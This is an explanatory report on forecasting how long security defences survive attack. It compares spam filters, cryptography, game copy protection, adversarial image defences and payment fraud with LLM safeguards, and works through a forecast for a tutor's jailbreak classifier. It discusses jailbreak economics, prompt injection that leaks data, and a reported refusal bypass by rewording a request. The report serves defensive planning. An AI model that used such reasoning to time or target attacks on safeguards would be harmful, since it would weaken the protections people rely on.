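In an invented example, a system has three flaws that each cause a failure every 10 hours on average, three that each cause one every 100 hours, and so on up to 100,000 hours.

| Hours of testing and fixing | Average time to the next failure |
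|---|---|
| 10 | 7 hours |
| 100 | 71 hours |
| 1,000 | 711 hours |

Each tenfold increase in testing removes roughly one group of flaws and leaves a group that is ten times as hard to trigger, so failures become ten times rarer. Engineers who want software to run for 10,000 hours between failures therefore expect to test it for at least 10,000 hours.

Brady and colleagues argue that in large systems the rate stays close to k/t over a wide range of testing times. It falls somewhat faster if small flaws are relatively scarce. The mathematics is closely related to the power law for repeated jailbreak attempts, where most of the remaining requests were also hard ones.

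The result leads to a simple forecast. If testers have spent T hours finding and fixing flaws, the chance that the public finds nothing new in its first s hours is

S = (T/(T+s))^k

This is the earlier formula for an unknown defence, with T in place of b and k in place of a. To give the defence an even chance of survival, the testers have to work as many hours as the public will if k = 1, and nearly four times as many if k = 3. An operator can estimate k from the dates of past discoveries, because each tenfold increase in total hours should turn up about 2.3 × k new flaws. The published bounties on LLM defences give too few dated discoveries in any one design to check whether discoveries follow this pattern.

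The formula assumes that the public attacks the same way the testers do, that every fix works and that no fix creates a new flaw. The first assumption is the weakest. Brady and colleagues report from their own experience that a debugging team soon reaches diminishing returns, but that a new tester often finds important bugs quickly in the same software. They therefore recommend having different people test in parallel. A public launch brings in thousands of new testers, so the actual chance of survival is probably lower than the formula gives.

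Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001) shows how large an advantage attackers have. In its example, a product has a million flaws, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker who works 1,000 hours a year will find about one, which is enough for an attack. A defender with 10 million hours a year will find about 10,000, but that is only 1% of the total, so there is a 99% chance that the defender has not found the attacker's flaw.

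The example makes all flaws equally hard to find, which is the worst case for the defender. In practice, people tend to find the same easy flaws, as the rediscovery rates and the many duplicate bounty reports show. LLM defenders can also block methods that resemble the ones they know. They will do better than 1%, but thorough testing doesn't guarantee that they have found what a particular attacker will find.

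### Why cryptography lasts longer

Encryption methods rest on assumptions that certain mathematical problems are too hard for an attacker to solve. *GAUGE* (Gupta and Rana, 2026) compiles the histories of 22 such assumptions and constructions. By 2025, attackers had broken 10 of them, at ages from 6 to 22 years. The other 12 were still unbroken, so their lifetimes are censored.

Survival was 86% at ten years and 45% at 22 years (95% interval 26% to 77%), calculated in the same way as for the 100 invented applications. The ten breaks came in clusters, with one group of researchers defeating several hash functions in 2004, so they provide less evidence than ten independent breaks would.

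As with LLMs, the lifetimes depend on what counts as failure. Gupta and Rana give the hash function MD4 a lifetime of 14 years, although Hans Dobbertin published a successful attack on it after six. They give SHA-1 22 years, until a practical attack, but researchers had described a theoretical one after ten. Using the earlier dates lowers the median for the whole set from 22 years to 17, and ten-year survival from 86% to 76%. The list probably also favours methods that lasted long enough to become well known. Researchers broke several candidates in the US government's 2017 competition for new encryption standards within weeks of publication.

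Even with these corrections, cryptographic lifetimes are far longer than those of LLM defences. An attacker without the key has to solve a precisely defined problem, and designers can easily make it harder. Each extra bit in a key doubles the work of trying every possible key, so designers can leave a very large margin for improved attacks. For the problem size behind ML-KEM-768, a current encryption standard, better methods reduced the estimated number of steps in an attack from 2^264 to 2^186 between 2008 and 2016, which is still far beyond any computer. The estimate did not fall further in the next nine years.

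Large margins don't help if somebody finds a completely new approach. A method called SIDH lasted 11 years, until researchers found an attack that broke it in about an hour on a laptop. All ten breaks in the data hit constructions such as hash functions and multivariate schemes. None hit factoring, discrete logarithms, error-correcting codes or the main lattice problems, although a large quantum computer would solve the first two.

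LLM defences don't require the attacker to solve a comparable problem. "Refuse harmful requests" has no exact definition, and the model has to accept ordinary language from everybody, so there are countless possible attacks. Doubling the safety training doesn't multiply an attacker's work by any known factor. A limit in ordinary code, such as the £50 cap on refunds, is closer to cryptography because no wording can change it. But it can still fail through a programming mistake, and the 22 histories don't include such mistakes.

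The cryptographic record does support layering defences that fail independently. Gupta and Rana consider a connection protected by two methods, with assumed chances of 3% and 5% of failing within five years. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in that time is 0.15%. Two methods based on the same kind of mathematics bring almost none of this benefit, just as a second, similar classifier adds little protection to an LLM.

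### Copy protection and the value of delay

A game publisher that uses copy protection gives attackers the whole program to study offline. Once somebody releases a crack (a version that runs without the protection), anyone can copy it and the publisher can't recall it. Developers who release open-weight models are in much the same position.

Lifetimes vary widely even for a single product. Denuvo is a commercial system that publishers have added to PC games since 2014. Crackers took over six months to crack *Rise of the Tomb Raider* in 2016, but five days to crack *Resident Evil 7* in January 2017. Some later games stayed uncracked until their publishers removed the protection, so those lifetimes are censored.

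Copy protection that lasts only a few months can still be worth paying for. In *Revenue Effects of Denuvo Digital Rights Management on PC Video Games*, William Volckmann (2024) studied 86 games released on Steam between 2014 and 2022. He estimated that a very early crack reduced a game's total revenue by 20% on average, while a crack after 12 weeks or more caused practically no loss. The 20% is approximate because he had to infer revenue from public data, and crackers may choose their targets partly by popularity.

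This is because most sales come early. Suppose a game earns £1 million in its first week and 20% less in each following week, for a total of £5 million. If piracy takes a fifth of sales after a crack appears, the publisher loses £1 million when the game is cracked at launch, about £260,000 when cracking takes six weeks, and about £70,000 when it takes 12. Protection that fails after three months therefore still gives the publisher most of the benefit.

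Delay is similarly valuable for an LLM defence if the help it blocks becomes less harmful with time. If a new model can find software flaws that no other tool can, a defence that holds for three months gives software companies three months to find and repair those flaws first. An improper refund, however, costs the travel agency as much next year as today, so delay saves the agency only the refunds it would have paid in the meantime.

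### Learned image classifiers

LLM defences are technically most similar to methods for protecting image classifiers against adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an image with small changes, often invisible to people, that make the classifier misidentify what it shows. As with jailbreaks, the attacker searches a huge space of inputs for one that a trained network handles badly.

Defensive distillation, an early defence against adversarial examples, appeared in November 2015. Its developers reported that it cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to under 0.5%. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published an attack that broke it about eight months later, in July 2016. In 2017 they defeated ten methods for detecting adversarial examples.

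The next group of defences lasted even less time. Carlini, Wagner and Anish Athalye examined nine defences accepted for a leading machine-learning conference in 2018. They broke six completely and one partially, and published the attacks in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* about three months before the conference opened. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Florian Tramèr and colleagues got past all 13 recent defences they chose. The adaptive attacks on 12 LLM defences in 2025 continued this pattern.

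A few approaches lasted, and their developers had made more modest claims. In 2017 Aleksander Mądry and colleagues trained a classifier on adversarial examples and reported that it correctly identified about 46% of attacked images from a standard set of small photographs. Stronger attacks published in 2020 reduced this only to 44%. Other researchers developed methods with mathematical guarantees, though only for small changes to an image. A claim of near-perfect protection should therefore make a forecaster suspicious unless skilled people have tried to break that defence.

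These lifetimes need adjusting in both directions. The attackers could usually study the classifier's internals, which outsiders can't do with a closed LLM, so a hosted defence may last longer. But the recorded times reflect when a handful of academics took an interest, and a defence that thousands of people attack from its first day could fail much sooner.

### Choosing a reference class

No single reference class fits every part of an LLM application. Among these fields, defences of image classifiers are the best starting point for a new filter or refusal-trained model, and the forecaster should then adjust for how many attackers there are and what access they have. Other classes are more useful for particular questions, such as how long a private method might last or what a delay is worth.

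| Reference class | Recorded lifetime | Main difference from LLM defences | How far it transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old flaws in OpenBSD | Median of at least 2.6 years per flaw, but a new report every 20 days | Most of the code stayed the same for years | Poorly, except as a warning not to confuse one flaw's life with the whole defence's |
| First flaw after a software release | Median of 110 days, or 83 counting flaws already public | Attackers had to learn new code | The number transfers poorly; the effect of familiarity transfers well |
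| Secret zero-days | Mean of 6.9 years; about one year by a practitioner's estimate | The software company couldn't see the attacks | As an upper limit for private bypasses |
| Large systems under test and repair | Failure rate falls as about 1/t | Retraining may reopen old weaknesses | Fairly well for a design that stays the same during testing |
| Cryptographic assumptions | About half survive 22 years | The attacker has to solve a defined mathematical problem | Hardly at all for trained defences; somewhat for limits enforced by code |
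| Copy protection for games | From days to more than six months | The attacker has the whole program and nobody can recall a crack | Well for open-weight models and for valuing delay |
| Defences of image classifiers | From before the conference to about eight months after publication | A few experts attacked, usually with access to the internals | Best of these for newly published filters and training methods |

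## Lifetimes of defences against spam, phishing and payment fraud

Spam, phishing and payment fraud are a better guide than image classifiers to how a defence holds up when many people attack it for money and its operator keeps updating it. Spammers, phishers and card fraudsters attack for a living and in large numbers, and companies have kept records of the results for over 20 years. Most of the people who broke defences of image classifiers were academics with no money at stake.

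By the first-bypass definition, these defences barely survive. The programmer Paul Graham (2002) reported in *Will Filters Kill Spam?* that he received 45 spam messages a day and his filter let through about one a week, or one in 315. An email service that filtered a billion spam messages a day equally well would still deliver more than three million of them daily, and most users would be very happy with it. Forecasters in these fields need to know how long a single trick keeps working and how much gets past the whole system, and the two have very different histories.

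### Spam filters and what their authors predicted

Early spam filters looked for fixed features, such as a subject line in capitals. *A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) instead describes a program that counted how often each word appeared in about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones. The program then used Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to estimate how likely each new message was to be spam from its 15 most informative words. It missed fewer than five spam messages in 1,000 and blocked no legitimate mail.

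Graham predicted that Bayesian filters would keep up with spammers by learning each new trick, and that if everybody filtered this well, spam would become unprofitable and spammers would give up. Jeremy Bowers's *Spam Filtering's Last Stand* argued the same year that Bayesian filtering would fail too.

Graham's first prediction held up well. He reported in *So Far, So Good* (2003) that his filter still caught over 99.7% of spam after a year, and that disguised words had made spam easier to catch. His filter gave a message containing "Viagra" a 98.5% chance of being spam on that word alone, and one containing "V1agra" 99.98%. In *On-line Supervised Spam Filter Evaluation*, Cormack and Lynam tested open-source filters on 49,086 messages that one person received in 2003 and 2004. Content filters could remove 98% of the spam while losing 0.1% of the legitimate mail. That catch rate is lower than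 Graham's but probably more reliable, because Graham tested his own filter on his own mail.

The second prediction failed. Spam grew from about 10% of email in 1998 to as much as 80% in 2007, and the security company Kaspersky still classed nearly half of all email as spam in 2024. Graham put the response rate at no more than 15 per million messages. If each response brings in £20 and a million messages cost £10 to send, a spammer takes in £300 per million without filters. If filters stop 99.5% of the messages, the spammer takes in only £1.50 and loses money. But spammers found cheaper ways to send mail, such as renting hijacked home computers for about $3 a month each. If a million messages cost £1, the same spammer makes a profit again.

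Spam filters lasted because their operators kept changing them. Microsoft trained Hotmail's first spam filter on mail labelled by 20 people, then left it unchanged for many months. Spammers soon learned which words to avoid. By 2007, more than 100,000 volunteers a day were labelling messages for Hotmail, and spammers were adapting to some new anti-spam techniques within a week of release.

The attackers' limitations also helped spam filters survive. Four years after predicting that filters would fail, Bowers admitted in *The War On Spam* that he had been wrong, but he still doubted that they could withstand the best possible attack. He thought spammers weren't good enough to mount one, and that anyone who was could earn more from honest work. Graham had relied on a similar weakness. Spamming software could misspell words, he wrote, but rewriting a sales pitch in neutral language "would take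 AI". LLMs can now do that for a fraction of a penny, so the success of filters in the 2000s somewhat overstates how well a text filter will do today, although spam filters can still use the sender's record and the links in a message.

### Which tricks died out

In *Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques* (2006), Calton Pu and Steve Webb tracked individual tricks through three years of spam. They used the tests in SpamAssassin, an open-source filter that gives a message points for each suspicious feature and blocks it if the total is too high. Irwin and Friedman summarise the results in *Spam Construction Trends*. Of 495 tests, 236 detected tricks that died out, 64 detected tricks that persisted alongside the filters, and 195 showed a mixed pattern.

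Irwin and Friedman repeated Pu and Webb's study on 169,274 messages and classed 51% of tricks as extinct, compared with 48% in the original. The two figures aren't really comparable, because Pu and Webb never published their exact criteria. Irwin and Friedman's formula also counted a trick as extinct if it never appeared in the messages, which inflates their total.

Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010), in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, ran six SpamAssassin releases on 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010. They compared how common each spamming trick was before and after SpamAssassin began testing for it.

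| Feature of the message | First release with a test for it | Share of spam before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faked Outlook message number | 2003 | 23% | 1% |
| Invalid date | 2002 | 23% | 4% |
| Subject line all in capitals | 2002 | 13% | 1% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 2003 | 1% | 5% |
| Sending computer named after its internet address | 2004 | 1% | 7% |

Most of the features that disappeared were easy for spammers to drop. An invalid date, for example, can be corrected in minutes. The last feature is typical of hijacked home computers, which spammers could not easily do without. Spammers can also keep using a trick after filters detect it, because the few points that one test adds to a message's spam score are not enough to block the message.

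Researchers may have overstated the role of filters in some of the extinctions. A trick that hid words with web formatting declined from late 2003, and Pu and Webb thought that filters had driven it out. Calais Guerra and colleagues saw support for this in the timing of SpamAssassin's tests for the trick. But those tests first appeared in 2004, so they can't have started the decline, though other filters may have.

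Each release of the spam filter became less effective as spammers changed their methods. The January 2007 release matched more features than any of the other five in over 65% of the spam from 2006, but in less than 30% of the spam from 2007. The comparison shows only which release matched best, so the January 2007 release may also have detected spam that another release matched better. Spammers also kept using old tricks. About a fifth of spam in 2010 belonged to a group that even the 2002 release could detect more than half the time.

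### One move by each side

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modelled spam filtering as a game. The filter gives each word a score, log(P(word | spam) ÷ P(word | legitimate)), and blocks a message if the total is above a threshold. The spammer gains 20 units when a spam message gets through and loses one unit for each word added to disguise it.

Suppose a message scores 6 points above the threshold, and each of the most innocent words available lowers the score by half a point. The spammer adds 12 words at a cost of 12 units, earns 20 units when the message gets through, and makes a profit of 8. A message 12 points above the threshold would need 24 words, which would cost more than the 20 units it could earn, so the spammer doesn't add them.

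The filter then uses its knowledge of the spammer's best move. For each message x′ that arrives, it works out which original spam messages the spammer would have turned into x′, and adds up their probabilities:

P_A(x′ | spam) = sum of P(x | spam) over every x that the spammer would send as x′

A message containing exactly the dozen words that a spammer would add now looks suspicious to the filter. Dalvi and colleagues tested both the spammer's additions and the filter's response on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list.

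| Stage of the game | Spam missed | Legitimate mail blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Before either side moves | 94 | 2 |
| The spammer adds words | 481 | 2 |
| The filter responds | 93 | 0 |

The filter recovered completely from a total failure without any new kind of defence. It recovered less well when the spammer replaced words with synonyms. Missed messages rose to 408, and the filter's response reduced them only to 164.

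These results assume that each side knows the other's costs and that the spammer knows the original filter exactly. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called this knowledge unrealistic and studied attackers who have to work out how a filter behaves. People attacking a hosted LLM usually have to do the same. The filter's recovery is just as optimistic, because a real operator would have to guess the spammer's next move.

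When Dalvi and colleagues let the game continue, the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. Once spammers used an innocent word heavily, the filter learned to treat it as a sign of spam, so they dropped it. The filter then learned to treat the word as innocent again, and they went back to it. An operator that retrains a jailbreak detector only on the latest attacks could fall into the same cycle, which is a good reason to keep old examples in the training data.

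### Phishing pages and their first hours

A phishing page imitates the website of a bank or other company to collect people's passwords. Browsers warn users about pages on a blocklist, so the time a page keeps working corresponds to the repair time of an LLM defence.

Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Sunrise to Sunset*, measured that time by working with a large financial company. Many fake pages load images or other files from the site they imitate, so the company could see visits to the fake pages in its records. Over a year, it recorded 4.8 million such visits by known customers.

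An average phishing attack lasted 21 hours from the first victim's visit to the last. Anti-phishing services took nearly nine hours to detect it. By then 63% of the victims had already visited, so even a perfect warning at the moment of detection would have come too late for them. Browser warnings cut a page's success rate to 44% of its earlier level within two hours of detection, and to below 10% after about seven hours.

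A few attacks were much more successful than average. The largest tenth accounted for 89% of victims, and the biggest attack lasted 259 days. Oest and colleagues could see only about 39% of the known phishing sites that imitated the company, because the others didn't load its files.

More recent figures also show that most phishing pages are short-lived, while a few last much longer. *7 Days Later* (2025) followed 286,237 phishing addresses after their detection and found a median lifespan of 5.5 hours and a mean of 54 hours. Google Safe Browsing, the blocklist behind several major browsers, flagged only 18.4% of them and took 4.5 days on average to do so. The study also found that pages that changed their appearance more than 100 times had a median life of 17 days, compared with under two hours for pages that barely changed. Frequent changes may help a page avoid detection, but a page also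 has to survive for some time to change 100 times.

Lim, Mok and colleagues (2025), in *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration*, measured from an earlier point, when someone registered the website's name. For names registered for phishing, the median time to detection was 16.3 days. This doesn't contradict the nine-hour figure, because attackers may hold a name for days before using it. Phishing sites stayed reachable for an average of 11.5 days after detection. Some names cost as little as $1, so an attacker loses very little money when one is taken down.

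The bank can still act after a phishing page has fooled a customer. At least 7.4% of the known customers who visited a phishing page later suffered a fraudulent transaction, on average 5.2 days after the visit. If the bank secures the account before the transaction, it prevents the loss even though every earlier defence has failed. A hold on refunds gives the travel agency the same chance to prevent a loss.

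### CAPTCHAs and the price of human labour

A CAPTCHA is a test, such as reading distorted letters, meant to distinguish people from programs. Websites use them to stop programs from opening accounts in bulk.

Programs solved one CAPTCHA design after another. In 2003 Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik reported a 92% success rate on a distorted-word test that Yahoo used. Microsoft introduced a design in 2002 and wanted programs to pass it no more than once in 10,000 attempts. Jeff Yan and Ahmad El Ahmad reported in 2008 that their program passed it about 60% of the time. Google's researchers then solved the hardest text version of the company's own reCAPTCHA with 99.8% accuracy, and the company moved to picture puzzles in 2014. Suphannee Sivakorn and colleagues solved 71% of those in 2016, and Andreas Plesner and colleagues solved all of them in 2024.

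The dates suggest that each design lasted between one and six years, but they are only the dates of published attacks, and spammers had no reason to publish theirs. Spammers could also pay people to solve the tests instead of waiting for a program that could. Marti Motoyama and colleagues found in *Re: CAPTCHAs* (2010) that the price of a thousand solutions had dropped from about $10 in 2007 to about $1.

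That price limits how much protection any CAPTCHA can give. If people will solve a thousand for $1, even a test that no program can pass adds only a tenth of a cent to the cost of an account. It deters only spammers who expect to make less than that from each account. Account bans on LLM services have a similar limit, since a ban costs an attacker little more than the price of a new access key.

### Chip cards and where the fraud went

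Payment cards used to store their details on a magnetic stripe, which criminals could easily copy. A chip card uses a secret key to produce a new code for each payment, so copying the data from one payment isn't enough to make a working card. British banks introduced chip cards with PINs between 2003 and 2006. The table gives losses on British cards as reported by the banks' trade body, now called UK Finance.

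| Year | Counterfeit cards | Card details used online, by phone or by post |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | £130 million | £151 million |
| 2008 | £170 million | £328 million |
| 2011 | £36 million | £221 million |
| 2018 | £16 million | £506 million |
| 2024 | Under £10 million | About £400 million |

Counterfeit fraud rose at first because the new chip cards still had a magnetic stripe. Criminals copied it and used the copies in countries where shops didn't yet check the chip. Once those countries had upgraded, counterfeit fraud almost disappeared and didn't come back, a result that few defences against spam, phishing or payment fraud have matched.

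Much of the fraud moved to payments where nobody checks the chip. The United States went through the same change later. Visa reported that counterfeit fraud fell 87% between September 2015 and March 2019 at American shops that had installed chip readers. But the Federal Reserve found that between 2015 and 2016, fraud on in-person card payments fell from $3.68 billion to $2.91 billion while fraud on remote payments rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. Remote fraud rose by more than in-person fraud fell, but online shopping was also growing, so remote fraud would probably have risen even without chips.

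Criminals changed methods again after moving online. Britain later required extra checks for many online payments, such as a code sent to the customer's phone. Remote card fraud fell for several years, then rose again in 2024 as criminals tricked customers into giving them the codes. That year, criminals took another £451 million by persuading people to transfer money to them.

The agency should expect the same kind of displacement. Its £50 cap on refunds will last, but fraudsters may instead claim many small refunds, or target travel vouchers or the staff who answer the phone. Suppose a new limit prevents £1,000 of improper refunds a week and 60% of that fraud moves to vouchers. The agency then saves £400 a week, although its refund records would show a £1,000 drop.

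### Malware detectors tested in time order

A misleading test can make malware detectors, which identify harmful programs, look durable. Researchers often shuffle the programs before dividing them into training and test sets. The detector then learns from programs newer than some of those it has to classify, which is impossible in real use.

*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2019) removed this advantage by training detectors on Android apps from 2014 and testing them on apps from the next two years in chronological order. One well-known detector had an F1 score of about 0.9 in a conventional test but averaged less than 0.6 over the two years. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

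In *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2023), Yizheng Chen, Zhoujie Ding and David Wagner found a similarly clear decline in a newer detector. They trained it on a year of apps, and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months. They then had the system choose a limited number of new apps for people to label, and retrained it on those apps. With this method, it missed 9% of malware over the following years, compared with 14% for the best earlier method.

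Retraining slows this decline, as it does for jailbreak detectors, but the operator has to pay for it indefinitely. Before relying on any developer's accuracy figure, the agency should ask whether every test example is newer than the training data.

### Raising the cost of each success

Apart from the chip, hardly any of these defences stopped a type of attack for good. They lasted because they made each success more expensive and because their operators kept updating them. Let q be the chance that an attempt succeeds, v the value of a success and c the cost of an attempt. An attack is profitable only if

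q × v > c, or q > c/v

Suppose each attempt to get an improper £50 refund from the agency costs a fraudster £3 in time and 50p for a new account. The fraudster has to succeed in more than 7% of attempts to make a profit, so a defence that lets 5% succeed is enough to make the fraud unprofitable. If the agency also cancels half of the improper refunds before paying them, the average value of a success drops to £25 and the break-even rate doubles to 14%.

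Automation undoes much of this. If a program makes each attempt for 1p and keeps using the same account, it breaks even at one success in 5,000. If the agency bans the account after every attempt, each attempt costs 51p and the break-even rate rises to about 1%. Bans can therefore greatly affect automated fraud even when they hardly affect human fraudsters.

Updating is just as important because attackers can improve q while everything else stays the same. In Dalvi and colleagues' game between a spammer and a filter, adding a few words raised the spammer's success rate from 20% to 100%, and the filter's response brought it back to 19%. An operator that responds every week loses at most a week's refunds at the higher rate, plus whatever it loses before noticing the problem.

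### Harms that need many successes and harms that need one

A high cost per successful attack protects an operator only if the attacker cares about profit. Many spammers and fraudsters do, but someone who wants revenge on an employer or instructions for a weapon may keep trying at a loss. Hobbyists also try to jailbreak chatbots without being paid.

The number of successes an attacker needs matters even more. Suppose a filter stops 99.9% of attempts, and an improved version stops 99.99%. If a spammer sends a million messages, 1,000 get past the first version and 100 get past the second, so the improvement removes 90% of the harm. But if a single success is enough and attackers make 10,000 independent attempts, at least one is practically certain to get past the first version, and there is still a 63% chance that at least one gets past the second.

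Bulk attacks are also easier to notice. If the operator has a 1% chance of noticing each use of a method, a spammer who uses it 1,000 times a day will almost certainly be noticed on the first day, while someone who uses it once has a 99% chance of going unnoticed. Spam filters improve partly because spammers give them so many examples, whereas an attacker who needs one answer gives the operator hardly anything to learn from.

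Whether an LLM application resembles an email service therefore depends on the particular harm.

| Possible harm | Successes the attacker needs | Can the operator notice or undo it? | Closest record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improper refunds from a customer-service assistant | Many | Yes, from the accounts, and it can cancel some | Payment fraud |
| Bulk use of free accounts | Many | Yes, by linking accounts and closing them | CAPTCHAs |
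| A separate scam message for each victim | Many | Often, from the volume of requests | Spam |
| One scam message sent unchanged to millions | One | Rarely, because the sending happens elsewhere | None of these |
| Private data leaked by an assistant that reads email | One | Sometimes, but it can't undo the leak | None of these |
| Dangerous instructions from a chatbot | One or a few | Rarely, and it can't withdraw an answer | None of these |

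Personalised scams and template scams look alike to a victim, but they differ greatly in how often the attacker has to get past the defence. A scammer who wants a personal message for each of 10,000 people has to do so repeatedly, while one who wants a single good template needs the LLM only once and can then send the message from anywhere.

Some dangerous projects fall between the two groups. Account bans and fast repairs can slow down a novice who needs many answers, much as they slow down spammers, but the history of spam gives us very little reason to expect them to stop an expert who needs only one answer.

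The travel agency's assistant can cause both kinds of harm. For refunds, the agency can draw on the record of payment fraud to forecast a weekly loss, even if attackers bypass the defence every day. But the assistant also reads emails that may contain customers' passport numbers, and one successful prompt injection could make it send those numbers to a stranger. For that harm, the agency still needs to forecast the time to the first bypass.

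## A forecast worked through with numbers

The travel agency could never afford the months of testing that this forecast requires, so suppose instead that a company offers the public a science tutor, with a classifier that blocks help with chemical weapons. The tutor launches on Monday 4 January 2027. A single dangerous answer could do harm, so the company wants to know when the first universal jailbreak is likely to appear.

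### A question that a stranger could settle

The forecast is for the date when somebody first reports a universal jailbreak of the tutor that independent reviewers then reproduce. Before launch, the company should publish rules that define several of these terms.

| Term | Rule |
|---|---|
| The tutor | The public version with all its updates, while it stays within stated limits on false refusals, delay and cost |
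| Universal | One written method that gets passing answers to at least eight of ten forbidden requests |
| Forbidden requests | A list with marking points, which the company gives the reviewers before launch |
| Passing answer | At least half as good as the answer from the same model without safeguards |
| Reproduced | Two reviewers with no stake in the company or the forecast repeat the method within 14 days, on a saved copy if the company has already blocked it |
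| Date | The day of the report, whatever the date of the reviewers' verdict |
| Withdrawal | If the tutor closes first, the observation is censored on that day |

The finder can send the method to the reviewers privately, so no one has to publish it to settle the question. The method has to be written down because a skilled attacker who improvises ten different attacks has not found a universal one. Clymer and colleagues similarly require a universal jailbreak to be automatic or trivial for a person to carry out.

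A list of forbidden requests prevents arguments about what the defence was for. Willison (2026) quotes Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the White House's report on the June jailbreak of Fable 5. She said the model refused to "review the code for security issues" but complied when asked to "fix this code", after which the testers did some further work by hand. Moussouris thought the model was working as intended, while the government treated the result as a jailbreak. An outsider could have used a list agreed in advance to decide who was right.

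The result of a public challenge can also change within days. On 9 February 2025, Jan Leike of Anthropic announced that someone had passed all eight levels of the company's public demo, after about 300,000 messages, but that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak (The Decoder, 2025). Anthropic later decided that one team had found one, so a forecasting question settled on the day of the announcement would have had the wrong answer.

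The company could instead ask about severity, for example the first jailbreak rated CJS-3 or above. But Anthropic lets reviewers raise a jailbreak's level at their discretion, so the question should use the initial score from the four axes.

### The starting estimate

The reference classes range from ten minutes of an expert's work at UK AISI to 3,700 hours of public attack on Anthropic's demo. For a new classifier by a competent company, a forecaster might estimate one universal jailbreak per 500 effective attacker-hours. This is a judgement, and another forecaster could reasonably choose 100 or 2,000 hours.

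The forecast's prior for the bypass rate is a gamma distribution with shape 1 and 500 prior hours. This has the same weight as observing one bypass in 500 hours of attack. It gives a 90% chance that the true average effort per bypass is between about 170 and 9,700 hours.

A gamma distribution with shape 1 assigns almost no probability to a defence that experts can break in seven hours on average, even though the institute has found such defences. This hardly matters for the tutor, because 1,700 hours of testing would almost certainly have exposed so weak a defence. But 500 hours would be far too high for an untested product such as the travel agency's assistant.

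### Adding the test

Suppose the tutor's testers, like those in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, find no universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours. The forecaster adds those hours to the 500, and the survival formula for an unknown defence becomes

S(H) = 2,200/(2,200 + H)

where H is the number of effective attacker-hours since launch. The tutor has a 69% chance of surviving the first 1,000 hours, 50% for 2,200 hours and 18% for 10,000.

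The test result fully applies only if the company launches the version it tested. Training the classifier on the testers' prompts can also make it look stronger than it is, since it may learn those testers' habits. The hypothetical developer described by Clymer and colleagues therefore trains on its red team's attacks only through the same patching process that will run after launch.

### From hours to dates

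The company expects 300 people a week to spend five hours each attacking the tutor, and assumes that a third of this work repeats what others have tried. That leaves 1,000 effective hours a week. At that rate, the median time to a universal jailbreak is 2.2 weeks, which gives a median date of 19 January. There is a 10% chance of one within the first two days and a 90% chance of one within about 20 weeks, by late May.

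The mean lifetime would be useless here because it is infinite unless the forecaster caps how long a lifetime can be. It equals the area under the survival curve, which is 2,200 × ln(1 + H/2,200) hours up to H and grows without limit as H increases. The mean is 7 weeks if lifetimes are capped at one year, 12 weeks if they are capped at ten years, and 17 weeks if they are capped at a hundred years. The company should therefore publish the median and the range from 10% to 90%.

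### Which inputs matter

The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the forecast | Median | 90% chance of a bypass by |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 weeks | 20 weeks |
| 100 prior hours | 1.8 weeks | 16 weeks |
| 2,000 prior hours | 3.7 weeks | 33 weeks |
| Each test hour counts as half an hour of public attack | 1.4 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Shape 2 | 0.9 weeks | 5 weeks |
| Shape 0.5 | 6.6 weeks | 4.2 years |
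| 100 effective hours a week | 22 weeks | 3.8 years |
| 10,000 effective hours a week | 1.5 days | 2 weeks |

A twentyfold difference in the prior hours only doubles the median, because most of the evidence comes from the test. The shape matters more, especially for the late end of the range. The size of the crowd is the least certain input, because nobody knows before launch whether the tutor will be obscure or a popular target. Any error in it changes the median by the same factor.

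The published forecast should include this uncertainty. Suppose the company gives a 50% chance to 1,000 hours a week and a 25% chance each to 100 and 10,000. Averaging the three survival curves leaves the median at 2.2 weeks but widens the range to between 17 hours and 49 weeks. The tutor has about a 10% chance of lasting a year.

This range is uncomfortably wide, but it still helps with planning. The company should have its repair team ready on launch day however many people attack, because even 100 hours of attacks a week gives a 10% chance of a universal jailbreak within 17 days.

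### Automation and repair

The forecast so far assumes a steady number of attacker-hours a week and an unchanging defence. Automation will probably increase those hours, and it can also build on partial successes. Anthropic reported that government testers in the US and UK had built an automated system that turned a less effective jailbreak into an effective universal one. A partial weakness left over from testing may therefore be more dangerous than it looks.

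Repair works the other way if the company blocks partial weaknesses before anyone develops them further. Suppose this wastes a quarter of the attackers' work, so that the tutor faces 750 effective hours a week at launch, while automation doubles the weekly total every 13 weeks. The hours after t weeks are

H(t) = 750 × (e^(gt) − 1)/g, with g = ln 2/13 = 0.053

The median rises from 2.2 weeks to 2.7, but the 90% point falls from 20 weeks to 16.5. Repair has the larger effect in the first few weeks, and later automation does. Both assumptions are guesses that the company can replace with figures from its logs.

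After the first universal jailbreak, how much of the time the defence holds also depends on repair. If the true rate is one universal jailbreak per 2,200 hours of work, the crowd works 1,000 hours a week and each repair takes three days, the defence would still hold about 84% of the time.

### Updating after launch

Each quiet week adds its effective hours to the 2,200. With 1,000 hours a week, the forecast changes as follows.

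| Quiet weeks so far | Hours in the formula | Chance of a bypass in the next week | Median further time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,200 | 31% | 2.2 weeks |
| 1 | 3,200 | 24% | 3.2 weeks |
| 4 | 6,200 | 14% | 6.2 weeks |
| 10 | 12,200 | 8% | 12.2 weeks |

A week counts as evidence only to the extent that people attacked. If the logs show 50 effective hours, the forecaster adds 50, however quiet the forums were. After a week or two, the logs will also give the company a fair idea of the size of the crowd, which is the largest uncertainty in the forecast. If the public loses interest, the company can keep a paid red team working. Clymer and colleagues recommend continuous testing after launch, with some testers spending months on the search.

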